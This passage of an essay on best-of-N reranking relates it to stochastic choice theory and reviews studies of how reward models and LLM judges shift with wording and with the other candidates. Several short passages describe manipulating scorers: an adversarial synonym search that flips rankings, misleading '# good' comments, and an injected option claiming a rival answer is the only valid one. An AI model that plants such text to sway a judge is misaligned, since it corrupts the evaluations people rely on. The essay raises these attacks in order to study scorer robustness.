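Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, modelled a chooser who notices each option with a fixed probability and then takes the best of those she has noticed. They proved that this is the only rule under which the effects of removing an option are asymmetric (of any two options, exactly one affects the other's chances) and do not depend on what else is on the menu. They also proved that anyone who knows the choice frequencies can work out her preferences and how likely she is to notice each option.

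In a working paper of the same name, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show that such a chooser can look intransitive. In their example, she notices the best option with probability 4/9, the middle one with probability 1/2 and the worst with probability 9/10. The best then beats the middle by 4/9 to 5/18, the middle beats the worst by 1/2 to 9/20, and the worst beats the best by 1/2 to 4/9. The rest of the time she notices neither option and chooses nothing. Manzini and Mariotti present this as a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. The three comparisons also form a cycle, though they don't call it one. Their explanation also fits reranking. The violation arises because better options are noticed less often, and it can't arise when better options are noticed more often.

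A reranker differs from this shopper in one important way. Noticing one laptop doesn't stop her from noticing another, whereas in best-of-N the answers compete for a limited number of draws. The model that Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, developed is a closer match. It gives a weight to each *set* of options, and the chance of considering a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets the menu allows. For the travel system at N = 2, the weights are:

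| Cities in the candidate set | Weight | City returned |
|---|---|---|
| Paris only | 16 | Paris |
| Lisbon and Paris | 16 | Lisbon |
| Ghent and Paris | 8 | Ghent |
| Lisbon only | 4 | Lisbon |
| Ghent and Lisbon | 4 | Ghent |
| Ghent only | 1 | Ghent |

Ruling out Paris leaves the last three rows, with a total weight of 9. Ghent wins in two of them, with a combined weight of 5, which gives 5/9 as before.

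Brady and Rehbeck showed that their model allows choices that random utility cannot explain. Random utility is the standard theory in which a chooser considers every option, but her ranking of them varies at random. In the *Supplement to "Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility"* (2016), they contrast their model with a chooser who thinks of some options before checking which are on the menu. The reranker that discards disallowed cities afterwards works this way, and its choices always fit random utility. So telling the generator about a restriction in advance allows a kind of inconsistency that filtering afterwards does not, though both can produce cycles.

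Some evidence suggests that people choose this way too. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online and varied how hard the options were to understand. The pooled data ruled out random utility, but not a model that combines Brady and Rehbeck's kind of attention with preferences that differ between people and stay the same at every level of difficulty. Under that model, about 24% of people chose something worse than their favourite because they overlooked options when the options were hard to understand, compared with 17% at medium difficulty and 4% when they were easy. This result doesn't confirm the model, but stable preferences with varying attention are a serious explanation of human inconsistency, and we know they are the correct explanation for a reranker with a fixed score.

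### Can an observer recover the ranking?

Choice frequencies can mislead, and with a reranker, removing an option to see how the others' shares change doesn't reliably reveal the scorer's ranking either. That test works in Manzini and Mariotti's model because removing a worse option never changes a better one's share. In a reranker, the removed option's draws go to the remaining options. Removing Paris raises Ghent's share from 13/49 to 5/9, even though Paris ranks below Ghent.

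*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) relies on a much weaker assumption, that removing an option from the menu never lowers the probability that the chooser considers any given set of the remaining options. Best-of-N with rescaled weights satisfies this. The paper proves that if an answer's share rises when another option joins the menu, the chooser must prefer that answer to the newcomer. Adding the newcomer can't make the chooser more likely to consider any set that excludes it, so the extra wins must come from sets that include it, where the answer beat it directly.

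Suppose the generator named all three cities equally often. Lisbon would win 1/4 of the time against Ghent alone and 1/3 of the time once Paris was also allowed, so an observer could infer that Lisbon ranks above Paris. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, however, no city's share rises when another is added. Cattaneo and colleagues also prove that, under their assumption alone, such rises are the only source of information about preferences, so an observer of the original travel system would learn nothing about its ranking.

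They also work out when an observer can trust a majority between two options. The observer sets a threshold, φ, and counts only majorities above it. This is safe if the chooser considers both options together at least (1 − φ)/φ times as often as she considers either one alone. For Ghent and Paris, both cities are in the candidate set 8 times in 25 and Paris is alone 16 times in 25, so φ must be at least 2/3. That threshold narrowly excludes Paris's 64% majority, which would have misled the observer, but it also excludes the two correct majorities, at 56%.

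Someone with access to the generator can work out the scorer's order much more easily, by dividing how often the system returns each answer by how often the generator proposes it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that these ratios put the answers in the scorer's order. Between Ghent and Paris, Ghent makes up 20% of proposals and 36% of final answers, a ratio of 1.8. Paris makes up 80% of proposals and 64% of final answers, a ratio of 0.8. The scorer therefore ranks Ghent higher, even though the system returns Paris more often. A customer who sees only the final answers can't calculate these ratios.

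### The generator sets the agenda

The generator influences which answer is selected because the scorer can only choose among the candidates the generator produces. If the generator produces an answer with probability p on each draw, the chance that the answer appears at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. An answer with a 1% chance per draw has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 92% chance among 256. An answer that the generator never produces can't be selected at any N, however highly the scorer would have rated it.

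A best-of-N system returns one of its candidates, so it can be right only if at least one candidate is right, as Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) point out in *LLM-as-an-Improver*. A better verifier can bring accuracy closer to the ceiling this sets, but only better candidates can raise that ceiling. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 school mathematics questions, and about 21% of the individual solutions were correct. Choosing with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one correct solution.

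The scorer's contribution is separate from the sampler's. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples can make a good answer more likely to appear without making it any easier to recognise. Reliable selection therefore needs further information, such as results from tests or a proof checker.

Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show that if the chance of noticing an option can vary freely with the menu, any preference order can produce any choice frequencies, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, reach a similar result for populations, where fixing the distribution of preferences rules out nothing unless attention is also restricted. In reranking, a generator whose proposals can change arbitrarily with the available options could therefore make the system display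 almost any pattern of choices, whatever the scorer's ranking.

In some systems, the scorer also influences which candidates it chooses among. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, the verifier records what seems wrong with each candidate. If none looks good enough, or too many checks remain unresolved, the generator uses those criticisms to repair the winner and the runner-up, and also tries a new approach. The verifier then chooses among the original winner and any new candidates that pass some basic checks. This method beat selection from the original candidates in 9 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most about four percentage points, and it solved some programming problems on which every original candidate was wrong.

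When the options are few and known in advance, a simpler remedy is to skip the generator and score every option. The travel system could score every allowed city, and it would then choose Ghent whenever the user could get there. Nobody can list every possible essay or proof, so for most requests the scorer can still choose only from what the generator produces.

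## Does the score change with the wording?

In the travel example, the scorer always ranked Ghent above Lisbon and Lisbon above Paris, so any cycle had to come from the random supply of candidates. Real scorers are less consistent because they compute scores from text, and rewording the text without changing its meaning often changes the score.

The wording can vary in the request, in the answers and, if the scorer is a judge, in its instructions. Rewording an answer can make a single ranking inconsistent, because two candidates with the same meaning may rank above and below a third, as "Repair the car" and "Get the car repaired" did earlier. Rewording the request leaves each ranking consistent, but two people who describe the same problem differently may get different rankings. A judge's instructions usually stay the same across requests, so their wording mainly determines which ranking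 everybody gets.

### How steady are reward models?

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on a standard set of requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote the texts with 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest apply to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

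The tests mainly compared rankings, not raw scores. Quotation marks arguably make an answer a little worse, which could justify a lower score, but adding the same quotation marks to both answers shouldn't change their order.

Accuracy fell under all three groups of transformations, in many cases below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The mathematics problems show one reason. In the original test, every correct solution put its final answer in a typeset box, and every wrong one put it under a heading that read "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, and accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. The scorer had evidently learned to look for the box. (Some of the other transformations are closer to attacks than to rewording. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.)

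To repair the problem, they paraphrased each answer in the training data and penalised the model for scoring the two versions differently. The quantity to minimise was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the rating in the training data, y′ is the paraphrase and α, usually 10, sets the weight of the penalty.

| Type of request | Fall in accuracy, ordinary training | Fall, with penalty | Accuracy on transformed texts, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
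|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 points | 7.9 | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 16.6 | 8.7 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 9.2 | 5.8 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 15.8 | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helps, but less than the first two columns suggest. Part of the smaller fall comes from a lower starting point, since the penalty reduced accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety requests, the penalised model was less accurate than the unpenalised one even on the transformed texts. Oddly, training on paraphrases did little to reduce the fall caused by paraphrases in two of the four categories. That fall went from 6.6 to 6.4 points in harder chat and from 4.9 to 5.5 in reasoning, so the gains in those categories came from the other transformations.

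The penalty also improved best-of-64. When the two scorers picked answers of nearly equal length, a language-model judge preferred the penalised scorer's pick 57–58% of the time.

Newer reward models still change their rankings when a request is reworded. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then wrote requests that each suited one style, and paraphrased every request twice. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy, put the four answers in the same order under all three phrasings 57.95% of the time. None of the 24 scorers they tested reached 61%. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a scorer that ranked at random would give the same order all three times about once in 576 attempts.

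Best-of-N could still make the same choice in some of the other 42% of cases, because the measure counts swaps that don't affect the winner, such as one between the third and fourth answers. A few paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since language models wrote them and the automatic similarity check was fairly loose.

A deliberate search for wording that reverses a ranking can usually disrupt the scores more than a random paraphrase. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words with the most influence on a score, has another model replace them with synonyms, and repeats the process until the ranking flips. It produced reversals in Skywork-Reward-V2 models too, and the proposed repairs undid only some of them. Such a search shows that reversals exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Best-of-N also searches over wording, though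 more mildly. If six of its candidates give the same advice, the choice among them depends on which phrasing scores highest.

### How steady are judges?

An LLM judge also needs instructions that tell it how to score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges rate answers from 1 to 5, then changed how the instructions presented the scale. They listed the grades from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. With GPT-4o as the judge, each change altered 16% to 28% of the scores, though the average shift was at most about a third of a point. Scores from smaller judges were mostly less stable.

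Adding a reference answer labelled with a score of 5 changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores. A reference answer gives the judge new information, and earlier work found that it makes scores more accurate, so these changes should not be counted as a wording effect.

A change in scores doesn't always change which candidate is chosen, but it easily can if it affects only some candidates, because on a five-point scale many are tied or one point apart.

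Some of this instability might be ordinary noise, since a judge can give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt. To separate noise from the effect of wording, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave each item to a judge four times, twice under each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It then compared the judge's agreement with itself across wordings to its agreement on identical prompts. Averaged over the judges steady enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about facts and by 18.1 points on ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop on coherence ratings ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3 8B.

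In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared how consistently LLM judges and people rate when their instructions are reworded. They wrote five versions of each judge's instructions and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Judges given the same version five times had a kappa of 0.89, but the average across versions was only 0.40. Human raters given the varied instructions still reached 0.80.

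Subasic and colleagues got the 0.89 with the judges' randomness turned almost off. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, the kappa for identical prompts was only 0.39, so randomness may reduce agreement as much as a change in wording does.

The consequences also vary a good deal by task. When a judge ranked four language models on answering factual questions, models changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between versions. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

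Training a model to score seems to make its scores less sensitive to wording. In RMGAP, two large language models that rated answers one at a time kept the same order across phrasings only 40% and 42% of the time, well below the best reward models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that rate how well a robot performed a task. General-purpose models could give the same movements quite different rewards when the description of the task changed, while dedicated reward models were much steadier.

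### Answers that look well sourced

An answer's presentation can also affect its score. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles and citation marks to one of each pair, so the correct verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 picked the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the effect, and naming a source was among the strongest triggers.

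These judges saw two answers at once, so the result doesn't directly show that citations would raise the score of an answer judged alone. But the judges' explanations often described the copy with citations as better supported or easier to verify, and a judge could make the same mistake when scoring a single answer.

When judges were given the strictest instructions to ignore citations, worse answers stopped winning because of them, but judges also began to declare ties when one answer had a visibly more complete chain of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate calls. The first converted both answers to a plain format that kept the reasoning but removed the presentation, and the second compared the results. A system that scores answers one at a time could also convert them to a plain format first.

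### A money pump from three wordings

Suppose an assistant program manages someone's weekend booking. Each day the traveller asks what to do, and the booking site offers to swap the current city for one other city for a $20 fee. The program scores both options and picks the one with the higher score. Assume that it always considers both, so the generator doesn't affect the choice, and that the fee lowers an option's score by 0.1.

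| Request | Ghent | Lisbon | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: "Where should I go this weekend?" | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday: "Which city should I visit this weekend?" | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Wednesday: "What city should I go to this weekend?" | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Every row is a complete and transitive ranking. The traveller starts with Ghent. On Monday the site offers Lisbon, which scores 1.7 after the fee against 1.2 for Ghent, so the program swaps. On Tuesday it offers Paris, which scores 1.3 after the fee against 1.1 for Lisbon, and the program swaps again. On Wednesday it offers Ghent, which scores 2.1 against 1.3 for Paris, and the program swaps a third time. The traveller has Ghent again and has paid $60, like the professor with the three contracts.

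The cycle needs only two cities, though three make it easy to see. If one wording puts Ghent above Lisbon and another puts Lisbon above Ghent, by more than the fee each time, swapping one city for the other and back loses $40. Any pair of answers that a rewording reverses is therefore a possible money pump.

Someone still has to vary the wording, and the booking site can't because the traveller writes the request. But people phrase the same request differently from day to day, and an AI agent working on a long task may rewrite its description of the task at each step.

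One policy from the debate about completeness is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. It helps only partly here. It blocks Wednesday's swap, because Ghent at a cost of $60 is worse than the Ghent booking the program gave up on Monday. But the traveller still ends up in Paris, $40 poorer, even though two of the three wordings rank Paris below Ghent.

### Isn't a score allowed to depend on the request?

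A defender of the scorer can reply that nothing has gone wrong, because the proof of consistency covered only a fixed request. Monday's and Tuesday's requests are different strings, so the scorer has a separate ranking for each, and its choices matched both.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that fully rewriting a judge's prompt effectively creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching between two equivalent prompts reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and concludes that "the judge" is the model together with its prompt.

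But the reply excuses too much to work as a defence of the scorer's coherence. Three cities can be ranked in six ways, so a scorer that may rank them differently for each of three wordings has 216 possible patterns of ranking, compared with six if it must ignore the wording. If all 216 count as coherent, so does the traveller's $60 loss. This is Rohin Shah's objection again, with the wording of the question in place of the history of swaps. As before, the answer is that someone has to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about.

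A difference between two requests should affect the ranking if it changes what would make a good answer. A scorer that ignored the request would pass every rewording test but be useless. For example, in Zhou and Li's test, one person needs a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another has to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop. A short, formal definition should rank highest only for the first person. The most accurate reward model in the test picked the intended answer out of four only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. So it wasn't sensitive enough to relevant differences between requests, and it was also too sensitive to irrelevant phrasing.

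*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a more extreme case of the same insensitivity. The experiment kept 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the scoring criterion, so the verdict should have reversed every time. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA.

A study of single words shows how hard it can be to tell the two faults apart. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In eight of the ten models, scores changed more steeply with a word's emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. When the question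 asked for the worst thing ever, scores on average changed more steeply among negative words, though only half the models showed this reversal individually.

Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people, who may choose the more extreme of two holidays both when asked which to take and when asked which to cancel. But both holiday questions settle the same choice, whereas asking for the greatest thing and asking for the worst thing are different questions. "War" should lose to "joy" as the greatest thing and beat it as the worst. The shift in sensitivity is reasonable too. If someone wants the greatest thing ever, it matters whether "love" beats "lunch", but hardly matters whether "murder" beats "theft", because both are bad answers.

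Changing "greatest" to "best" was the fairer test of wording, and the scores stayed highly correlated in all ten models. But many of the models scored common words higher than rarer words of similar tone, perhaps because of a bias inherited from the language models they were built on. Reward models may also be poor at telling bad answers apart, because people train them by picking the better answer, never the worse one. Best-of-N would sometimes need to make that distinction, because it has to return an answer even when every candidate is bad.

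In other cases, whether a difference should affect the score depends on what the score is for. Citations shouldn't affect a verdict on whether an answer is correct, but they should count if the user needs to check it. Even a faithful paraphrase can carry information, since someone who asks about "the kids" may want a chattier answer than someone who asks about "the children". Researchers can also mistake a change of meaning for a change of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the question. A "yes" then meant the opposite, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

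Human raters are a sensible standard for how much a scorer's ratings can acceptably change with the wording. Rewording the instructions lowered people's kappa by about 0.1 in the research that Subasic and colleagues cite, while the judges' kappa fell by about 0.5.

### One ranking from several wordings

The simplest way to stop the money pump is to keep using Monday's request. The program would pay $20 to exchange Ghent for Lisbon and then refuse the other offers. Its choices would be consistent, but they would depend on how the traveller happened to word that request.

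Averaging the scores over the three wordings is less arbitrary. Ghent averages 1.3, Lisbon 1.2 and Paris 1.1, so a program that always used these averages would keep Ghent and pay nothing. An average of fixed scores is itself a fixed score, so the proof of consistency applies to it.

Taking the majority result across the three wordings for each pair of cities doesn't give a consistent ranking. Lisbon beats Ghent under two of the wordings, Paris beats Lisbon under two, and Ghent beats Paris under two. These majorities form a cycle even though the ranking under each wording is transitive, a problem known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

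Averaging may also improve accuracy. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, averaging a judge's scores over five versions of its instructions raised their correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, and by 0.05 and 0.08 on two others. They acknowledge that averaging five runs of a single version might have produced some of this gain. The correlations rose further when they kept only the items on which more than half of the versions gave the same score, but best-of-N has to score every candidate. Using five versions also requires five times as many scores, or 320 for 64 candidates.

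Engineers can choose the versions of a judge's instructions in advance, but they can't choose the wording of the request, because users write it. To give users with the same problem the same average scores, a system would have to convert their requests into the same standard set of wordings. A language model would have to do that conversion, and it might convert two equivalent requests differently.

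## Does the score change with the other candidates?

The score can change with the other candidates whenever the scorer reads several answers together, as a listwise judge does. A language model computes each word from all the text before it, so its score for one answer can depend on the other answers in its prompt.

Suppose a listwise judge rates the car advice from 0 to 10, once with two candidates and once with three.

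| Candidate | Score with two in view | Score with three in view |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the car | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| B: sell it and buy a newer used one | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| D: lease a new car | (absent) | 3.0 |

The system returns B from the first set and A from the second, although D came last. Perhaps the lease led the judge to give more weight to monthly costs, which favour repairing. Each column is a transitive ranking, but no fixed set of scores for the candidates could produce both choices.

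Random sampling determines which answers compete, and when scores depend on the other candidates rather than being fixed, it also determines how those answers rank against each other. If D appears in a third of the candidate sets that contain A and B, the judge will reverse its ranking of A and B in that third, even though the request and instructions are the same.

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang et al., 2026) shows what keeps an option's score from depending on the other candidates in models that return a probability for each option on a list. It requires that the order of the list make no difference and that adding an option leave the odds between the others unchanged. The second requirement is Luce's choice axiom. If every option has a nonzero probability, a model meets both requirements only when each option's probability is proportional to exp(s), where s depends only on the request and that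 option. This is because, if the odds between A and B are the same in every set, they must equal the odds in the set containing only A and B, where no other option can affect them. A language model's design guarantees this independence only if the computation of one option's score cannot use another option's text. Otherwise the model has to learn to ignore that text.

Luce's axiom asks for more than best-of-N needs, because the odds between two answers can shift without changing which one is ahead.

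### Reward models that read all the answers

Some designers deliberately score candidates together. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a reward model that reads a principle (such as "prefer short answers"), a request and a group of answers. In one output it writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking from best to worst. They chose this design partly to save compute, since ranking many candidates by comparing pairs takes many calls, and each call takes more compute if the judge reasons first. They also expected training on relative quality to generalise better than training on absolute scores. Because the model writes both the scores and the ranking as text, the two can disagree, so part of the training reward goes to outputs in which they agree.

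In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) encourage their judge to compare each answer with the others. They also instruct it to break near-ties with small differences, such as 7.9 against 8.1, and to put all the answers in a strict order. A second network then reads the judge's reasoning and produces the final scores. This system was right on 82.8% of comparisons in one benchmark and 72.1% in another, while a pointwise reward model trained on the same data was right on 75.7% and 65.8%. But the pointwise model did no written reasoning, so the gain may not come from seeing the other answers. When Lee and colleagues trained a listwise judge to reason and used its written scores directly, it was right on only 64.0% of comparisons in the second benchmark.

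Even a model called pointwise may score answers jointly. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10. But the model is given all the answers together. It first writes principles for judging them, then a critique of them all that includes the scores, so an extra candidate could change both the criteria and the scores. They chose this format because it lets one model rate a single answer, a pair or a larger group. They sample several critiques, shuffling the answers each time, and add up each answer's scores. Shuffling reduces the effect of an answer's position, but its score can still depend on which other answers are present.

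Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used joint scoring only during training. They wanted to train a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without human labels. Earlier work suggested that language models judge more reliably when they assess several items together, so the researchers had a language model assess solutions in batches and trained a reward model on its assessments. They had to correct for the fact that a batch's joint score could become very high when every solution had its first error marked at the same step, wherever the errors really were. The finished reward model scores each solution alone, so its rankings are menu-independent even though the assessments it was trained on weren't.

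### The Jev experiment

Rajput and colleagues measured how much added options affect Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code in advance, then made 299,463 calls, which cost $6.79.

The texts were short messages, such as questions to a bank, to sort by intent, and news articles to sort by topic. Jev first chose between the right label and the strongest wrong label. The researchers then added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds, ln(P(right)/P(wrong)). A shift of 0.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 1 nat by about 2.7.

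Jev's answers to identical calls vary slightly, which would make any raw difference look too large. So Rajput and colleagues ran every set of options twice and estimated the squared systematic shift as the average of

Δ² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where Δ is the observed change in log-odds, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between two runs of the same three-option set and of the same two-option set. The difference between two runs contains the noise of both, which is why the correction is halved.

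| Added label | Shift in log-odds, message datasets (nats) | Top choice changed, banking messages |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |
| None (same question repeated) | | 1.0% |

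The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The shifts come from close cases, where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%. These were about a quarter of the total. Among the banking messages, the top choice changed in 14–16% of close cases, or 31% with a paraphrase.

The changes in the first row are the hardest to justify. The unrelated label received only about 0.1% of the probability, so it was almost never the new top choice, and nearly all the changes must have been swaps between the two original labels. Accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so the swaps corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

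The shift grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, it was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat could move a probability of 70% down to 46% or up to 86%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Padding from the same dataset had a smaller effect: at 255 options, the shift was 0.80 nats and accuracy was 83.9%. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call had no measurable effect, so the cause isn't simply a longer input.

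Rajput and colleagues also ran the close cases through the two small open models: Kev-4B, the separate scorer, and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which reads the whole list.

| Model | Shift from one added option (nats) | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

The independent scorer was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options but lost the most accuracy as the list grew. Each extra option is another one it might score too high.

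### What carries over to reranking?

Jev's task was classification, choosing among short labels, exactly one of which was right. A reranker chooses among long answers that may all be partly right, and it usually has far fewer than 255 of them. There's no reason to expect a listwise reward model to show the same shift of 0.2 nats or to change its winner 5% of the time.

The mechanism applies to listwise judges because they also read their options together. The method applies too, since a researcher could have a judge score two answers, add a third and score them again, then repeat both steps to measure the noise.

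Other models also depend on the list, but the direction of the effect varies. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) tested Laya, an open model of the same kind as Jev, on synthetic texts. Each doubling of the list moved the log-odds by 0.24 to 2.07 nats towards the right answer, whereas long lists of unrelated labels moved Jev away from it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might favour "very important" over "not very important" by 84% to 7%. Without it, the split might be 75% to 15%, lowering the odds from 12:1 to 5:1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on six conditions from economics, including completeness and transitivity. Of these, the models met independence from irrelevant options least well.

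In real reranking, the difficulty of the questions can look like menu dependence. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had a judge rank pools of candidate solutions to 15,336 questions. In the pools where right answers were rarest, the judge put a right answer above a wrong one less than half the time. Its reliability followed much the same pattern when every pool contained exactly two right answers and six wrong ones, with the judge still doing badly on questions that the generator rarely got right. At least part of the effect therefore came from the difficulty of the questions and not from the mix of answers.

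### Copies and decoys

It isn't obvious that the odds should stay constant when the added option is a copy. Suppose a judge gives selling the car a 55% chance of being the best advice and repairing it 45%, and then a third candidate recommends selling in different words. Under Luce's axiom, the new answer also gets a weight of 55, so repairing falls to 45/155, or 29%, even though the new answer adds nothing. Under elimination by aspects, a rival theory from the psychologist Amos Tversky, the two versions of selling should split the original 55% and leave repairing at 45%.

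The second result describes the advice more sensibly, but it's worse for a system that returns the single most probable answer. Each version of selling now has 27.5%, so the system switches to repairing, even though the versions of selling together still have a majority. Under Luce's axiom, selling would have stayed ahead.

Jev's results were between what the two theories predict. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received about a third of the wrong labels' combined probability, not half. So the largest shift in the experiment was partly a reasonable response to a near-copy.

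Near-copies are common in best-of-N because generators often repeat their stock answers. A judge that divides a fixed total among the candidates could give the most common advice lower scores because its copies share that total. Merging duplicates before scoring, which Teng and colleagues suggest for their own model, would avoid this. A pointwise reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores each answer separately.

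A decoy is an added option that changes how people see the original ones. A shopper torn between a cheap laptop and a fast one may lean towards the second after seeing another that costs as much as the fast one but runs more slowly. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer had the opposite effect on Jev. It took probability from the wrong answer and moved the log-odds 0.10 nats towards the right one. This wasn't the classic decoy test, because the added labels weren't clearly inferior versions of the wrong answer.

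An attacker could also choose the most damaging extra option. Teng and colleagues tried ten irrelevant options on each question, and on 10.9% of questions at least one of them moved Jev's answer from one original option to another. Asking identical copies of the question also changed the answer on 5.1%, so roughly half of the effect was noise. They also gave open models an extra option stating that a particular wrong answer was the only valid choice. This redirected between 3% and 55% of decisions, depending on how the model read the list. A best-of-N candidate could include a similar statement about one of its rivals. Scoring each answer alone would stop it from changing another answer's score, though it could still praise itself.

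### What does scoring alone cost?

Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the dependence on other options, with no shift above 0.02 nats. But the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's usual choice. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the usual choice.

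Scoring options separately doesn't have to lower accuracy. Teng and colleagues trained models that read each option separately to score the right one above the others. The options were compared only during training, so the finished model didn't need to see them together. It was right 79.5% of the time with one base model and 78.0% with another, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for joint reading with the same training data. Neither difference was statistically significant. Before training, separate reading had trailed by 6.0 and 2.9 points on validation questions. After training, it still trailed by about 4 points on a task that the training data didn't cover.

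In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) found that separate scoring beat joint scoring by 2.8 points in small models, on a scale corrected for guessing, when both were trained with about the same amount of compute. The advantage appeared only when both started from a model already trained to rate one candidate at a time, and separate scoring needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model.

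Where joint scoring does better, ties may explain much of its lead. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the intended answer out of four 36.8% of the time when it saw all four together, and 20.0% of the time when it rated them one at a time. The second figure is below the 25% expected from guessing because a tie for first place counted as a failure. The best pointwise reward models scored higher than the Qwen model did with either method. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that a judge's separate scores tied in 67% of pairs. Choosing between two answers by those scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick, while asking the judge to compare the two directly achieved 61.2%. Scoring answers separately on a finer scale might also achieve some of that gain.

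### When the other answers are evidence

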